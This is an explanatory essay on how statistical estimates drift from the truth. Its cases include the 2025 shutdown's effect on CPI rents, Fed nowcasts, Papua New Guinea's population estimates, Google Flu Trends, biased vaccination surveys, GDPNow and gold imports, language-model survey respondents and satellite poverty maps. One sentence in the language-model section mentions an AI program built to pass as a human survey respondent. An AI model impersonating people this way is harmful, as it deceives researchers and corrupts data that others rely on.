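The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices every month for the consumer price index (CPI), the main American measure of inflation. The government shutdown that stopped the household jobs survey in October 2025 also stopped price collection. Collection resumed on 14 November, and the BLS decided not to collect October's prices retroactively. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, asking shops and tenants about October would have been expensive and possibly inaccurate.

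For most goods and services, the agency reused the September price. This did limited damage, because the November price included any change since September, so the change appeared a month late.

Rents took longer to put right because of the way the BLS measures them. Rents change slowly, so it divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year. One panel reports in January and July, the next in February and August, and so on. Every month the agency compares the current panel's rents with the same homes' rents six months earlier and spreads the change evenly over the six months:

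index this month = index last month × (rents now / rents six months ago)^(1/6)

If a panel's rents have gone up by 1.5 per cent in six months, the index rises by about 0.25 per cent.

October's panel had last reported in April. When a rent is missing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally estimates it from similar homes surveyed that month, but in October 2025 there were none. Under its rules, the BLS then carried forward the last rents it had collected. It used April's rents for October, so the ratio in the formula was exactly 1 and the index did not move. Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the BLS call unchanged rents "an unlikely economic reality".

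The BLS used the rule anyway, partly because staff feared that a new method invented at the last minute would look like manipulation. A change of that size also requires public notice and comment, and the agency's computer systems could run only the existing procedure without long delays. The direction of the error was predictable, because carrying rents forward makes inflation look too low when rents are rising. The agency announced that the effect would disappear in April 2026, when the panel was next due to be surveyed.

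Bowman and Brown later recalculated the index with four other ways of filling in October, one of them in two versions. The first two columns of figures below are for tenants' rents, and the last is for owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. All figures are 12-month increases in per cent.

| How October is filled in | Rent, March 2026 | Rent, April 2026 | Owners' equivalent rent, March 2026 |
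|---|---|---|---|
| Published: April 2025 rents carried forward | 2.56 | 2.79 | 3.09 |
| Backcast: November's monthly change | 2.81 | 2.81 | 3.44 |
| Interpolation: average of September's and November's changes | 2.83 | 2.80 | 3.37 |
| Forecast: the panel's average change since 2021 | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.52 |
| Random rises and falls, home by home, based on the panel's history | 3.06 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| The same, with an allowance for ageing buildings | 3.11 | 2.79 | 3.69 |

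From October to March, published rent inflation was a quarter to half a percentage point lower than under the alternatives. Rent and owners' equivalent rent make up about a third of the CPI, so annual CPI inflation was probably 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points too low. The correction was also misleading, because published rent inflation rose from 2.56 per cent in March to 2.79 per cent in April, as if rents had started to accelerate. Under every alternative, rent inflation was flat or falling.

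All six versions agree almost perfectly in April, which Bowman and Brown take as confirmation that the problem resolved itself as the agency had promised. It did, but the agreement is no evidence about which method was best, because it follows from the formula. Let A be the panel's rents in April 2025, B its rents in April 2026, and x whatever figure the agency enters for October. The panel's two contributions to the index multiply to

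(x / A)^(1/6) × (B / x)^(1/6) = (B / A)^(1/6)

and x cancels out. The BLS could have entered any number for October and still have had the right index level in April. The remaining small differences come from changes in the sample and its weights.

Nobody will ever know what October's rents were, but April's figures allow a rough guess. The published index jumped by 0.49 per cent in April, which implies that the panel's rents had risen by about 3.0 per cent in a year. If they rose steadily, the index should have gone up by about 0.24 per cent in October, which is almost exactly what the backcast gives. The methods that relied on the panel's history gave 0.44 to 0.53 per cent, because they drew on years when rents were rising faster. On this assumption they overshot by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about as much as the crude rule undershot. Rents may rise faster in summer than in winter, in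 which case the historical methods did somewhat better than this, but a more elaborate method still did not guarantee a better number.

### What the Federal Reserve's economists did

When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates on 10 December 2025, the latest consumer price index (CPI) figures were from September. The November index came out eight days later, but without monthly inflation rates for October or November in most categories. The missing rates were a problem for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, whose daily inflation nowcast needs past monthly rates as inputs.

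The Cleveland Fed handled the missing October figure by giving the model its own output. According to the bank's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025), staff used the model's estimate of October inflation as of 17 December, the day before the release, to calculate an October price level. They then calculated November's inflation as the change from that level to the published November index.

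Suppose the index was 100.00 in September and 100.30 in November, and the model estimates that prices rose by 0.25 per cent in October. The October level is then 100.25, which leaves a rise of 0.05 per cent for November. If prices actually rose by 0.10 per cent in October, the November figure should have been 0.20. The error in the October estimate causes an opposite error in November, but the two-month total is right because the BLS measured the index in both September and November. The bank described its October and November rates as "model-dependent" and not official.

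Doing this for one missing month is reasonable, and the published November index limits the error. If several months in a row were missing, the model would rely on more and more of its own estimates, and nothing would correct them until the next measured index.

Economists at the New York Fed instead used a model that separates lasting inflation from temporary ups and downs and can handle missing months. They gave it only the measured change from September to November and let it estimate how that change divided between the two months. The New York Fed's *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026), by Martín Almuzara and Geert Mesters, tracks the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. The model's estimate of November inflation fell from 0.23 per cent to 0.12 per cent after that month's CPI came out, which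 looked like a marked slowdown. The slowdown largely disappeared when the December figures arrived. Underlying inflation for December came out at 2.83 per cent a year, up from 2.55 per cent in September.

Almuzara and Mesters conclude that the November data were unusually low, probably because price collectors had started late in the month. Other economists had suspected the same at the time, since late November is a season of holiday discounts. The model helped to expose the bad measurement, but only after the December prices arrived. Until then, its estimate had fallen along with the bad data. Its estimate for housing also remained lower in December than in September, and part of that difference may be due to the missing October rent increase, which the published index did not recover until April.

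The shutdown also prevented the Census Bureau from interviewing households about their spending in October and November 2025. The BLS uses those interviews to decide how much each product counts in the CPI, and no later survey will fill this gap as neatly. In May 2026 the BLS held public meetings with outside experts on how to deal with it.

### Papua New Guinea: three years

Papua New Guinea's government planned a census for 2020, postponed it to 2021 because of the pandemic, and later postponed it again to 2024. The previous census, in 2011, counted 7.3 million people, but according to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that count was unreliable and the last credible census was in 2000. Official population estimates for 2022 ranged from 9 to 11 million.

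In December 2022 the newspaper *The Australian* published a much higher number, 17 million, from an unreleased United Nations report that reportedly combined satellite modelling, housing data and household surveys. The difference mattered for almost every statistic about the country. According to the Lowy article, a population of 17 million would have moved Papua New Guinea from the lower-middle-income group to the low-income group. It would also have meant fewer doctors and police officers per person, and a Covid-19 vaccination rate even lower than the recorded 3.3 per cent.

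The article gives good reasons to doubt the figure of 17 million people in 2022. To reach it from the 5.2 million in the 2000 census, the population would have had to grow by 5.5 per cent a year for 22 years, doubling every 13 years. The disputed 2011 census implied annual growth of 3.1 per cent.

The government's published estimate was 11,781,559 people in 2021, 5 million fewer than in the leaked draft. PNG's National Statistical Office produced it with the UN Population Fund and WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. *National Population Estimate 2021* describes the method, which starts from places where people had recently been counted. The counts included a listing of buildings in towns and a household survey by Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Statisticians then looked for relationships between the number of people in those places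 and features visible on maps and satellite images, such as night lights, the steepness of the land and the distance to a clinic, and used those relationships to estimate the population of the rest of the country.

The same approach can go badly wrong in the countryside. The Lowy article argues that satellite modelling works poorly in a country where 92 of 96 districts are rural, though it offers no test of this. Trees hide some roofs, and a visible roof may belong to a kitchen or a store. Even with a perfect count of houses, the population estimate depends on how many people live in each. If there are 2 million houses, an average of 5 people per house gives a population of 10 million, while 5.9 gives 11.8 million. The net survey could inflate this average because families that receive nets according to their size have a reason to overstate it, though this error has not been established.

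Census interviewers worked from June to the end of October 2024. They counted 10,185,363 people, according to the PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). That is 1.6 million fewer than the model had estimated for 2021, and the gap understates the model's error because the population grew between 2021 and 2024. The table therefore adjusts the census count back to 2021, using each region's average growth rate between the last two censuses.

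| Region | Model, 2021 (millions) | Census, carried back to 2021 (millions) | Model above census (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 | 3.43 | 33 |
| Islands | 1.76 | 1.38 | 28 |
| Momase (northern mainland) | 3.04 | 2.52 | 21 |
| Southern, including the capital | 2.41 | 2.09 | 15 |
| Whole country | 11.78 | 9.43 | 25 |

If the census is right, the model overestimated the national population by a quarter, and its percentage error was twice as large in the Highlands as in the south. A ministry that divided a school budget by the modelled figures would have given the Highlands too large a share, and reducing every region's figure by the same percentage would not have changed that. The error was smallest in the region that contains the capital, Port Moresby, where a listing of buildings would have helped most. This pattern fits the doubts about rural areas, but four regions are too few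 to prove it.

But the census may be wrong too. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) reports that the count had many administrative and logistical problems and ended more than three months after its original deadline. Michael Kabuni, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, wrote that it fell short of the United Nations' standards for reliable census data. The questionnaire had only six questions. Interviewers also recorded people wherever they were at the time, and in a count that lasts over four months, people who move can be counted twice or missed.

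If the model's estimate of 11.8 million people in 2021 was correct, growth of 2.6 per cent a year would have raised the population to 12.7 million by 2024, and the census must have missed one person in five. That would be a very poor census but not an impossible one, since South Africa's missed nearly a third of the population in 2022. If the leaked figure of 17 million was correct, the population would have grown to about 17.9 million, and the census must have missed 43 per cent of it. The census therefore makes the leaked figure very hard to believe, but the 2021 estimate could still be closer to the truth than the table suggests. A separate sample survey of who was missed, like South Africa's, would reduce the uncertainty.

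The government's use of the modelled total is harder to trace than the Canadian ministry's use of the crop estimates. The statistical office offered it for planning schools and other services, but said it did not replace a census. For at least one important decision, the creation of seven new electoral districts in 2022, the government used the 2011 census instead. According to the Lowy article, some districts remained too large and others should not have been divided at all. The modelled total was a quarter too high and its errors varied widely between regions, so using it might not have produced better boundaries.

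Statisticians have used the same method in Burkina Faso, where armed violence kept census workers out of parts of the country in 2019. The model had a smaller task there because it only filled gaps in a census. Interviewers had just counted most of the population, and the model could be trained on their results. But the areas they missed were the dangerous ones, and satellite images can still show a village's roofs long after its inhabitants have fled.

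In each case, people found the errors because somebody measured again, and how much they learned depended on the quality of that measurement. Canadian statisticians can calculate the percentage error for each crop every December. In the United States, later data from the rent panel corrected the index but couldn't show what rents had been in October. In Papua New Guinea, a doubtful census can only narrow the range of population estimates. Without these later measurements, Canada's record crops of 2025 would have been recorded as merely good, and American rents would have permanently appeared about a quarter of a per cent lower.

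## Why do estimates drift from the truth without warning?

An estimate can be far wrong while its stated uncertainty stays small. Analysts calculate that uncertainty from what they have, usually the number of answers in a sample or the size of a model's past errors. Neither reveals a new bias, or one that affects all the data in the same way. Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts:

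average squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is the scatter between repeated estimates from the same source, and bias is the error they have in common. A margin of error normally covers only the variance. If a survey has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and a bias of 10 points, its published margin will be plus or minus 0.2 points, but its estimate will be off by about 10 points.

The biases in this section had different causes. A search engine changed while a flu model depended on it, and the respondents to two vaccination surveys were unrepresentative. An event occurred that was unlike anything in an economic growth model's data, and researchers used language models to answer surveys in place of people.

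### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Americans' Google searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came about two weeks later. Google's engineers went through 50 million search terms and kept the 45 whose popularity best matched 1,152 past CDC figures.

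With so many candidate search terms, some will match the flu by chance and others because they are also popular in winter. Searches about high school basketball followed the flu closely because both peak in winter. The engineers removed those searches by hand, but they could only remove the odd terms they noticed. When swine flu broke out in 2009, outside the normal season, the model missed it, and Google updated the model.

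Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and in February 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

The most likely cause is drift, a change in the relationship between the signals and the quantity they are used to estimate. For example, Google began suggesting further search terms alongside its results in June 2011, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who looked up the flu might then click on a suggested search for flu treatments. Google's flu model used each term's share of all searches, so the extra clicks raised its estimates even if no more people were ill. Policy can also cause drift, when people react to decisions based on an estimate.

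The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 search terms the model used, so nobody outside the company could rerun it. Alarming news coverage may have added to the error in early 2013, though it cannot explain two years of overestimates.

Ground truth was available every week from the CDC, but Google did not use it to correct its model. The errors were easy to predict, because one large overestimate usually came right after another. A simple calculation from the CDC's latest figures and the time of year had an average error 36 per cent smaller than Google's. Combining the CDC figures with Google's estimates, and allowing for Google's recent errors, cut the average error by 52 per cent.

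The combination was also about a quarter more accurate than the CDC-based calculation alone, so the searches contained useful information about flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers about their analysis of the failure, that such problems are not inherent to big data.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Forecasters still use search data, but together with official figures. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University combined searches with CDC surveillance, and its flu forecasts were among the most accurate in the CDC's annual contests, according to two of its members, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*. The OECD uses Google searches to estimate weekly GDP in 46 countries, as Takada and Izumi (2025) note in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*. Such estimates can still drift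 in the same way. When people take their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine, search volumes change for reasons unrelated to illness or the economy.

### Vaccination surveys

In early 2021 several American surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The CDC also collected records of the doses given, so statisticians could check the survey results. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count.

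| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Invited people who took part (%) | Error by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitation in the user's Facebook feed | 1 | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a round | Text message and email | 6–8 | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a round | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 50 | 4.2 |

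The smallest survey was the most accurate, and the only one with realistic margins of error. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Household Pulse intervals excluded it in almost every round, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph.

An identity that the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 explains how so many answers can contain so little information:

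error = ρ × σ × √((N − n) / n)

Here N is the population size and n is the number of people who answer. σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, which is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding to the survey and the answer itself. It is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to respond.

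The United States has about 255 million adults. With 250,000 responses, the square root is √(254,750,000 / 250,000), or 31.9. Taking σ as 0.5, a correlation of 0.0107 gives

0.0107 × 0.5 × 31.9 = 0.17

which is an error of 17 percentage points. Allowing for the survey's weights lowers the necessary correlation to about 0.009.

When hardly anyone answers a survey, a correlation of 0.01 between being vaccinated and responding can reflect a large difference in response rates. If half of all adults are vaccinated and the survey reports 67 per cent, this correlation means that about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults responded, twice the rate among unvaccinated adults. In a random sample of the same population, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006.

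By the same arithmetic, the 250,000 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of 9 people. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5 / √n on an evenly split question, which equals 0.17 when n is about 9. Bradley and colleagues reach a similar estimate, with an effective sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021. Recruiting another 250,000 people the same way would have narrowed the margin of error but not reduced the bias.

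Weighting did not remove the bias. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education. Adults with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21 per cent of its weighted sample but 39 per cent of the population. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. The remaining error must come from something neither survey's weights captured, possibly political views or living in the countryside.

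Recruitment mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos round using only age and gender, its error rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was off by 11. A small sample doesn't make a survey accurate, however. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the CDC figure.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination but say it was meant to spot trends and local outbreaks. A constant bias doesn't affect those uses, because it cancels out when an analyst compares two dates or two places. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate nearly matched the CDC's. They calculate that by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey.

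Their defence holds for the ranking of states and is consistent with Bradley and colleagues' figures for May. It is weaker for trends in vaccination, because the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level. The bias can grow like this even if the same sort of people keep responding. Vaccination depended mostly on eligibility in January, but by May it depended on personal choice, and people who chose to be vaccinated were probably also more willing to answer a health survey.

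The Facebook survey ended in June 2022 (*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, 2023), but later research has found the same problem in other countries. In India, the international version of the survey had about 25,000 responses and was 37 points too high on average, while a survey of about 2,700 people was 14 points too high (*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*).

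*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 German surveys of adults under 60 with official vaccination records. The surveys' estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, and 29 of the 34 confidence intervals missed the official rate. If these were the usual 95 per cent intervals, only about two should have missed. Most of the early surveys were too low and most of the later ones too high, a reversal like the one in the UK's Labour Force Survey. Surveys that selected people at random and let them answer in more than one way were the most accurate, with an average error of 4 points, and weighting generally helped.

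Statisticians can correct a skewed source more thoroughly if they have detailed official data to compare it with. Takada and Izumi did this to estimate how many people get a large pay rise when they change jobs, a figure that takes 6 to 13 months to appear in official statistics. They used records from Japan's largest private employment agency. Its clients were younger than all full-time employees who changed jobs (31 on average, compared with about 40) and more likely to have a degree (79 per cent, compared with 35 per cent).

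The correction is a form of weighting. If it used education alone, each graduate would count as 35/79, or 0.44 of a person, and each non-graduate as 65/21, or 3.1 people. Takada and Izumi use more characteristics and find the corrected figures accurate enough for a preliminary release. But they calculate the weights from individual records in the official survey, so the method speeds up official statistics but cannot replace them.

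### Gold bars and American growth

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes a running estimate of US economic growth called GDPNow. On 28 February 2025, its estimate for the first quarter fell from 2.3 per cent to −1.5 per cent (Pendered 2025, *GDPNow*). These are annualised rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The drop looked like the start of a recession, and the financial press covered it.

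The cause was a rise in gold imports, from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, as investors who feared new tariffs moved gold bars from foreign vaults to American ones. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports, because some of the spending goes on goods made abroad. If a shop imports a million dollars' worth of shirts and stores them, its stocks and the country's imports both rise by a million, and GDP stays the same. Gold that an investor keeps in a vault adds nothing to consumption or business stocks, so official statisticians leave it out of the imports they subtract, but GDPNow subtracted it like any other import.

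Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, calculates that gold imports in January and February averaged about 22 billion dollars a month more than in the previous quarter, or 266 billion a year. That is roughly 0.9 per cent of GDP. Annualising a quarter's change multiplies it by about four, so the gold could have lowered measured growth by 3.6 percentage points. The actual effect on GDPNow was a little more than half that, partly because the model also used other information to estimate trade.

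Pat Higgins, who developed the model, had trouble finding the gold in the official data. The bars were counted under "finished metal shapes", a category of industrial supplies, and the early trade report gave only the total for industrial supplies. The line labelled as gold showed nothing unusual. Swiss export figures gave an earlier clue, but the model did not use them.

On 6 March, when the full trade report came out, the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second version of its GDP growth nowcast that excluded gold. The original version fell as low as −3.7 per cent on 1 April (Atlanta Fed). The final nowcasts for the quarter were −2.7 per cent with gold and −1.5 per cent without it, while the first official estimate was −0.3 per cent (Higgins 2025, *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*). The version without gold became the standard one on 30 April, the day that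 official estimate came out.

The model's past errors gave no reason to expect one this large. Since 2021, its final estimates had missed the first official figure by an average of 0.65 percentage points, using the gold-adjusted version for this quarter. If such errors follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.6 points either side of an estimate. For the original version's final estimate, the interval would have run from −4.3 to −1.1 per cent, which excludes the official figure of −0.3 per cent. An interval based on past errors accounts only for the kinds of surprise that have already happened, and gold imports had never been so large.

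Removing the gold halved the final error, from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Much of the rest came from inventories, the stocks of unsold goods that firms hold. They added 0.3 points to growth in the model's estimate, but 2.25 points in the official figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes GDP. The Bureau had raised its inventory figure for March because imports had surged and firms' reported stocks did not seem to include all the goods. By one estimate that Higgins cites, this adjustment added 1.2 points to growth. Without it, official growth would have been about −1.5 per cent, the same as the gold-adjusted estimate. The match is partly luck, because other errors offset each other, but it shows that the "true" value also depended on officials' judgement.

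Disagreement between nowcasts gave a partial warning. In mid-April the gold-adjusted GDPNow stood at −0.1 per cent and the New York Fed's model at about 2.6 (Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025)). The gap of nearly three points showed that at least one model was badly wrong, but not which one. The New York figure turned out to be 2.9 points too high, a larger miss than the one that had made headlines.

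### Language models as survey respondents

The AI program that Sean Westwood built to pass as a human respondent showed how fake answers could slip into a real survey. Some researchers and companies now generate answers on purpose, by giving a language model a description, such as a 45-year-old married woman with a degree who votes Republican, and asking it to answer as that person would. This is fast and cheap. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test in which fourteen models answered 68 questions on behalf of 100 people, for a total of $1.27.

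In July 2026 the OECD warned that such simulations are reliable for exploring ideas but not for representing a population. It cites a 2024 test in which Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the characteristics of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Study. They asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. The average ratings were close to the participants' own.

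The relationships between the model's answers and people's characteristics did not match the human data. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how ratings change with each trait, such as age, income or party, when the others stay the same. Forty-eight per cent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. An analyst could have reported that older people feel warmer towards a group when they feel cooler. The answers to the same prompt also changed between April and July 2023, after an update to the model.

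An average can be right even when the estimates for the groups within it are wrong. Suppose half the population lives in cities and half in the countryside, and a policy is supported by 60 per cent of people in cities and 40 per cent in the countryside. If a model estimates 80 and 20 per cent, it still gets the national figure of 50 per cent right, but it triples the gap between the two groups.

Newer models make this kind of error too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an American survey and one covering 63 countries. When asked for the probability of each answer, three of the four models reproduced the overall distribution of opinion fairly well. But the models greatly overstated how closely people's answers follow their political leaning. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence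 in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers.

A ministry that used such answers to target an information campaign would often choose the wrong people. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and picked the wrong group as the most extreme in at least half of cases. No model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually answer. On the American questions, the table and the best model were both right 58.9 per cent of the time. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table.

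Larger and newer models have not solved the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on how closely their answers resembled real survey data. The best reached 0.81, about the same as a statistical model that uses only other people's answers (0.82), while real answers from the same people scored 0.89. *Probable but Not Valid*, a later round of the same testing, compared successive releases in ten product lines. In five of them, the newest release did clearly worse than an earlier one.

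Other tests are more encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of 57 consumer surveys in which GPT-4o reached about 90 per cent of the correlation expected from repeating the survey with people. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans that used each person's interview and survey answers. The simulations correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of their answers to other questions, compared with 60.4 per cent when the model was given only their demographics. People who answered the questions twice gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to the practical limit. But the researchers had to interview everybody first, which governments hope to avoid.

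Simulated answers can also help to choose which ideas to test in a real trial. Hou and Wang report that the effects of experiments on simulated and real people correlate substantially, although the simulated effects tend to be larger. A health ministry could use simulated answers to narrow twenty draft leaflets to three, then test those on people.

The usual margin of error is especially misleading here, because analysts can shrink it by generating more answers at almost no cost. For an evenly split question, the 95 per cent margin is about 3 points either side with 1,000 simulated answers and 0.3 with 100,000. This margin covers only how precisely the analyst knows the model's average answer. It leaves out the difference between the model and real people, which Hou and Wang point out can only be measured by comparison with human data.

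The difference between model estimates and real opinion can be large even for familiar questions. The polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the matter, found that models' estimates of approval for Donald Trump and of voting intentions were off by 4 to 23 points (FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025)). Tests on well-known surveys may overstate the models' accuracy, because the results may have been in their training data.

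Accuracy on one topic is also weak evidence of accuracy on the next. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Boelaert and colleagues that language models' answers vary too little and have a systematic bias that changes unpredictably from topic to topic. Some checks need no human answers, such as asking the same question in different words, but they test only whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. If a ministry tests a model on trust in banks and then uses it to estimate support for a new benefit, it will not know how wrong the second estimate is until it surveys people about the benefit.

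## Which people and places do the estimates get most wrong?

Language models tend to exaggerate the differences between groups of people. Models that estimate wealth from satellite images usually do the opposite, making the poorest villages look richer than they are and the richest look poorer. This error, called shrinkage, results from the way researchers train the models.

### Why poor villages look richer

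Researchers usually train a model to minimize its average squared error. Suppose villages with tin roofs and one lit street look alike in satellite images, but half have a wealth score of 20 and half a score of 40. If the model predicts 20 for all of them, the squared errors are 0 and 400, an average of 200. If it predicts 30, every squared error is 100. The trained model therefore predicts 30, which is 10 points too high for the poorer villages and 10 too low for the richer ones.

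Across a whole country, the relation between predictions and true values is often close to a straight line:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + random error

Without shrinkage, k would be 1. If the predictions are right on average, m equals (1 − k) times the average wealth. In an invented country with an average of 40 and a k of 0.6, m is 0.4 × 40, or 16. Leaving out the random error, the model then gives these predictions:

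| True wealth | Predicted wealth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | +12 |
| 20 | 28 | +8 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 52 | −8 |
| 80 | 64 | −16 |

If the government gives aid to villages with a predicted score below 20, only those with a true score below 6.7 qualify, so a village with a true score of 10 gets nothing.

Shrinkage also makes successful programmes look weaker. If a programme raises a village's wealth from Y to Y + 10, the predicted change is

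(0.6 × (Y + 10) + 16) − (0.6 × Y + 16) = 6

The m cancels out and the true effect is multiplied by k, which statisticians call attenuation. A ministry that required a gain of at least 8 points would cancel a programme that had achieved 10.

### Correcting shrinkage without a new survey

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, measured shrinkage in a neural network trained to predict wealth from satellite images. The training labels were wealth scores from 0 to 100, taken from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). They covered about 69,000 clusters, each a village or neighbourhood with 20 to 30 interviewed households. The researchers trained the network on three-fifths of the clusters, used another fifth to measure the shrinkage, and tested the results on the rest.

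The predictions explained 74 to 76 per cent of the variation in wealth, which is good for this kind of model, but k was only 0.79. The two figures are close because k equals R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, when a model makes the best possible use of its images. Even an accurate model can therefore understate a programme's effect by about a fifth.

Pettersson and colleagues also prove that the measured effect of a programme is, on average, k times the true effect. The proof assumes the programme went to randomly chosen villages and that the random part of the prediction error is unrelated to the programme. A programme that handed out tin roofs would break the second assumption, because it would change the images more than it changed wealth.

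The simpler of their two corrections, linear calibration, reverses the straight line. Analysts estimate k and m from surveyed villages that the model has not trained on, then calculate

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k

In the invented country, a prediction of 22 becomes (22 − 16) / 0.6, or 10, and a measured effect of 6 becomes 10. The random error grows too, so a typical error of 6 points around the line becomes 10. Linear calibration therefore works better for averages over many villages than for single villages. It also keeps the villages in the same order, so a government that gives aid to the poorest fifth would choose the same villages as before.

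Tweedie's correction, which takes its name from a statistician, uses the distribution of the predictions and can correct some values more than others. The general formula is

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth + σ² × s) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the random error, and s is how quickly predictions become more common as the predicted value rises (formally, the slope of the logarithm of their density). Because s is positive below the most common value and negative above it, the added term moves predictions towards that value, and dividing by k spreads them out again. But Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1 in their tests on real data. With a plus sign, the formula could not then have reduced shrinkage, so the improvement they report suggests that their calculation subtracted the term.

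The first test of the corrections was a simulation with known effects between −2 and 2. It included two other methods for comparison. One, from Ratledge and colleagues (2022), penalises the model during training for errors in any one fifth of the wealth distribution. The other uses new survey data.

| Method | What it needs | Measured effect per unit of true effect | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
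| No correction | Nothing | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Changed training | Retraining the model | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| New labels for 10% of cases | A new survey | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | Old labels | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | Old labels | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The gains on real data were smaller. Pettersson and colleagues averaged wealth by district and compared the predictions with the surveys. Tweedie's correction raised k from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In districts with at least 100 surveyed clusters, k reached 0.99. Changing the training worked better on the real data than in the simulation. It raised k for individual clusters from 0.79 to 0.99, but the share of variation explained fell to between 67 and 70 per cent.

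They also compared villages in districts that had received World Bank or Chinese aid projects with villages elsewhere, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. Tweedie's correction brought the predicted wealth gap closer to the surveyed one in 20 cases and moved it further away in 9, and the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.57 points. The comparison shows that the map can reproduce a difference that a survey would find, but it doesn't measure the effects of aid. Villages in districts with Chinese health projects were nearly 20 points richer than the others, presumably because the projects went to richer places.

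Both corrections depend on the old labels still describing the present. Suppose k has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 since the last survey. A programme worth 10 points now looks like 5, and dividing by the old k gives 8.3 instead of 10. If a drought makes every village 10 points poorer without changing its roofs or roads, neither the predictions nor the corrected values change. The tests could not reveal this problem because Pettersson and colleagues split the clusters at random, so clusters from the same surveys were in both the calibration and the test data. They warn that their methods deal only with shrinkage and that users should not treat the corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

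### Towns and countryside

Satellite images show clearly whether a place is urban or rural, and in most countries towns are richer than the countryside. A model can therefore score well nationally even if it does little to identify who is poor within a town or a rural area.

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) compares satellite-based poverty rankings with survey rankings in ten countries, including Nigeria, India and the United States. In each country, a model trained on three-quarters of the areas was used to rank the rest. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the model put every area in the same order as the survey, ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 when urban and rural areas were ranked together. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone.

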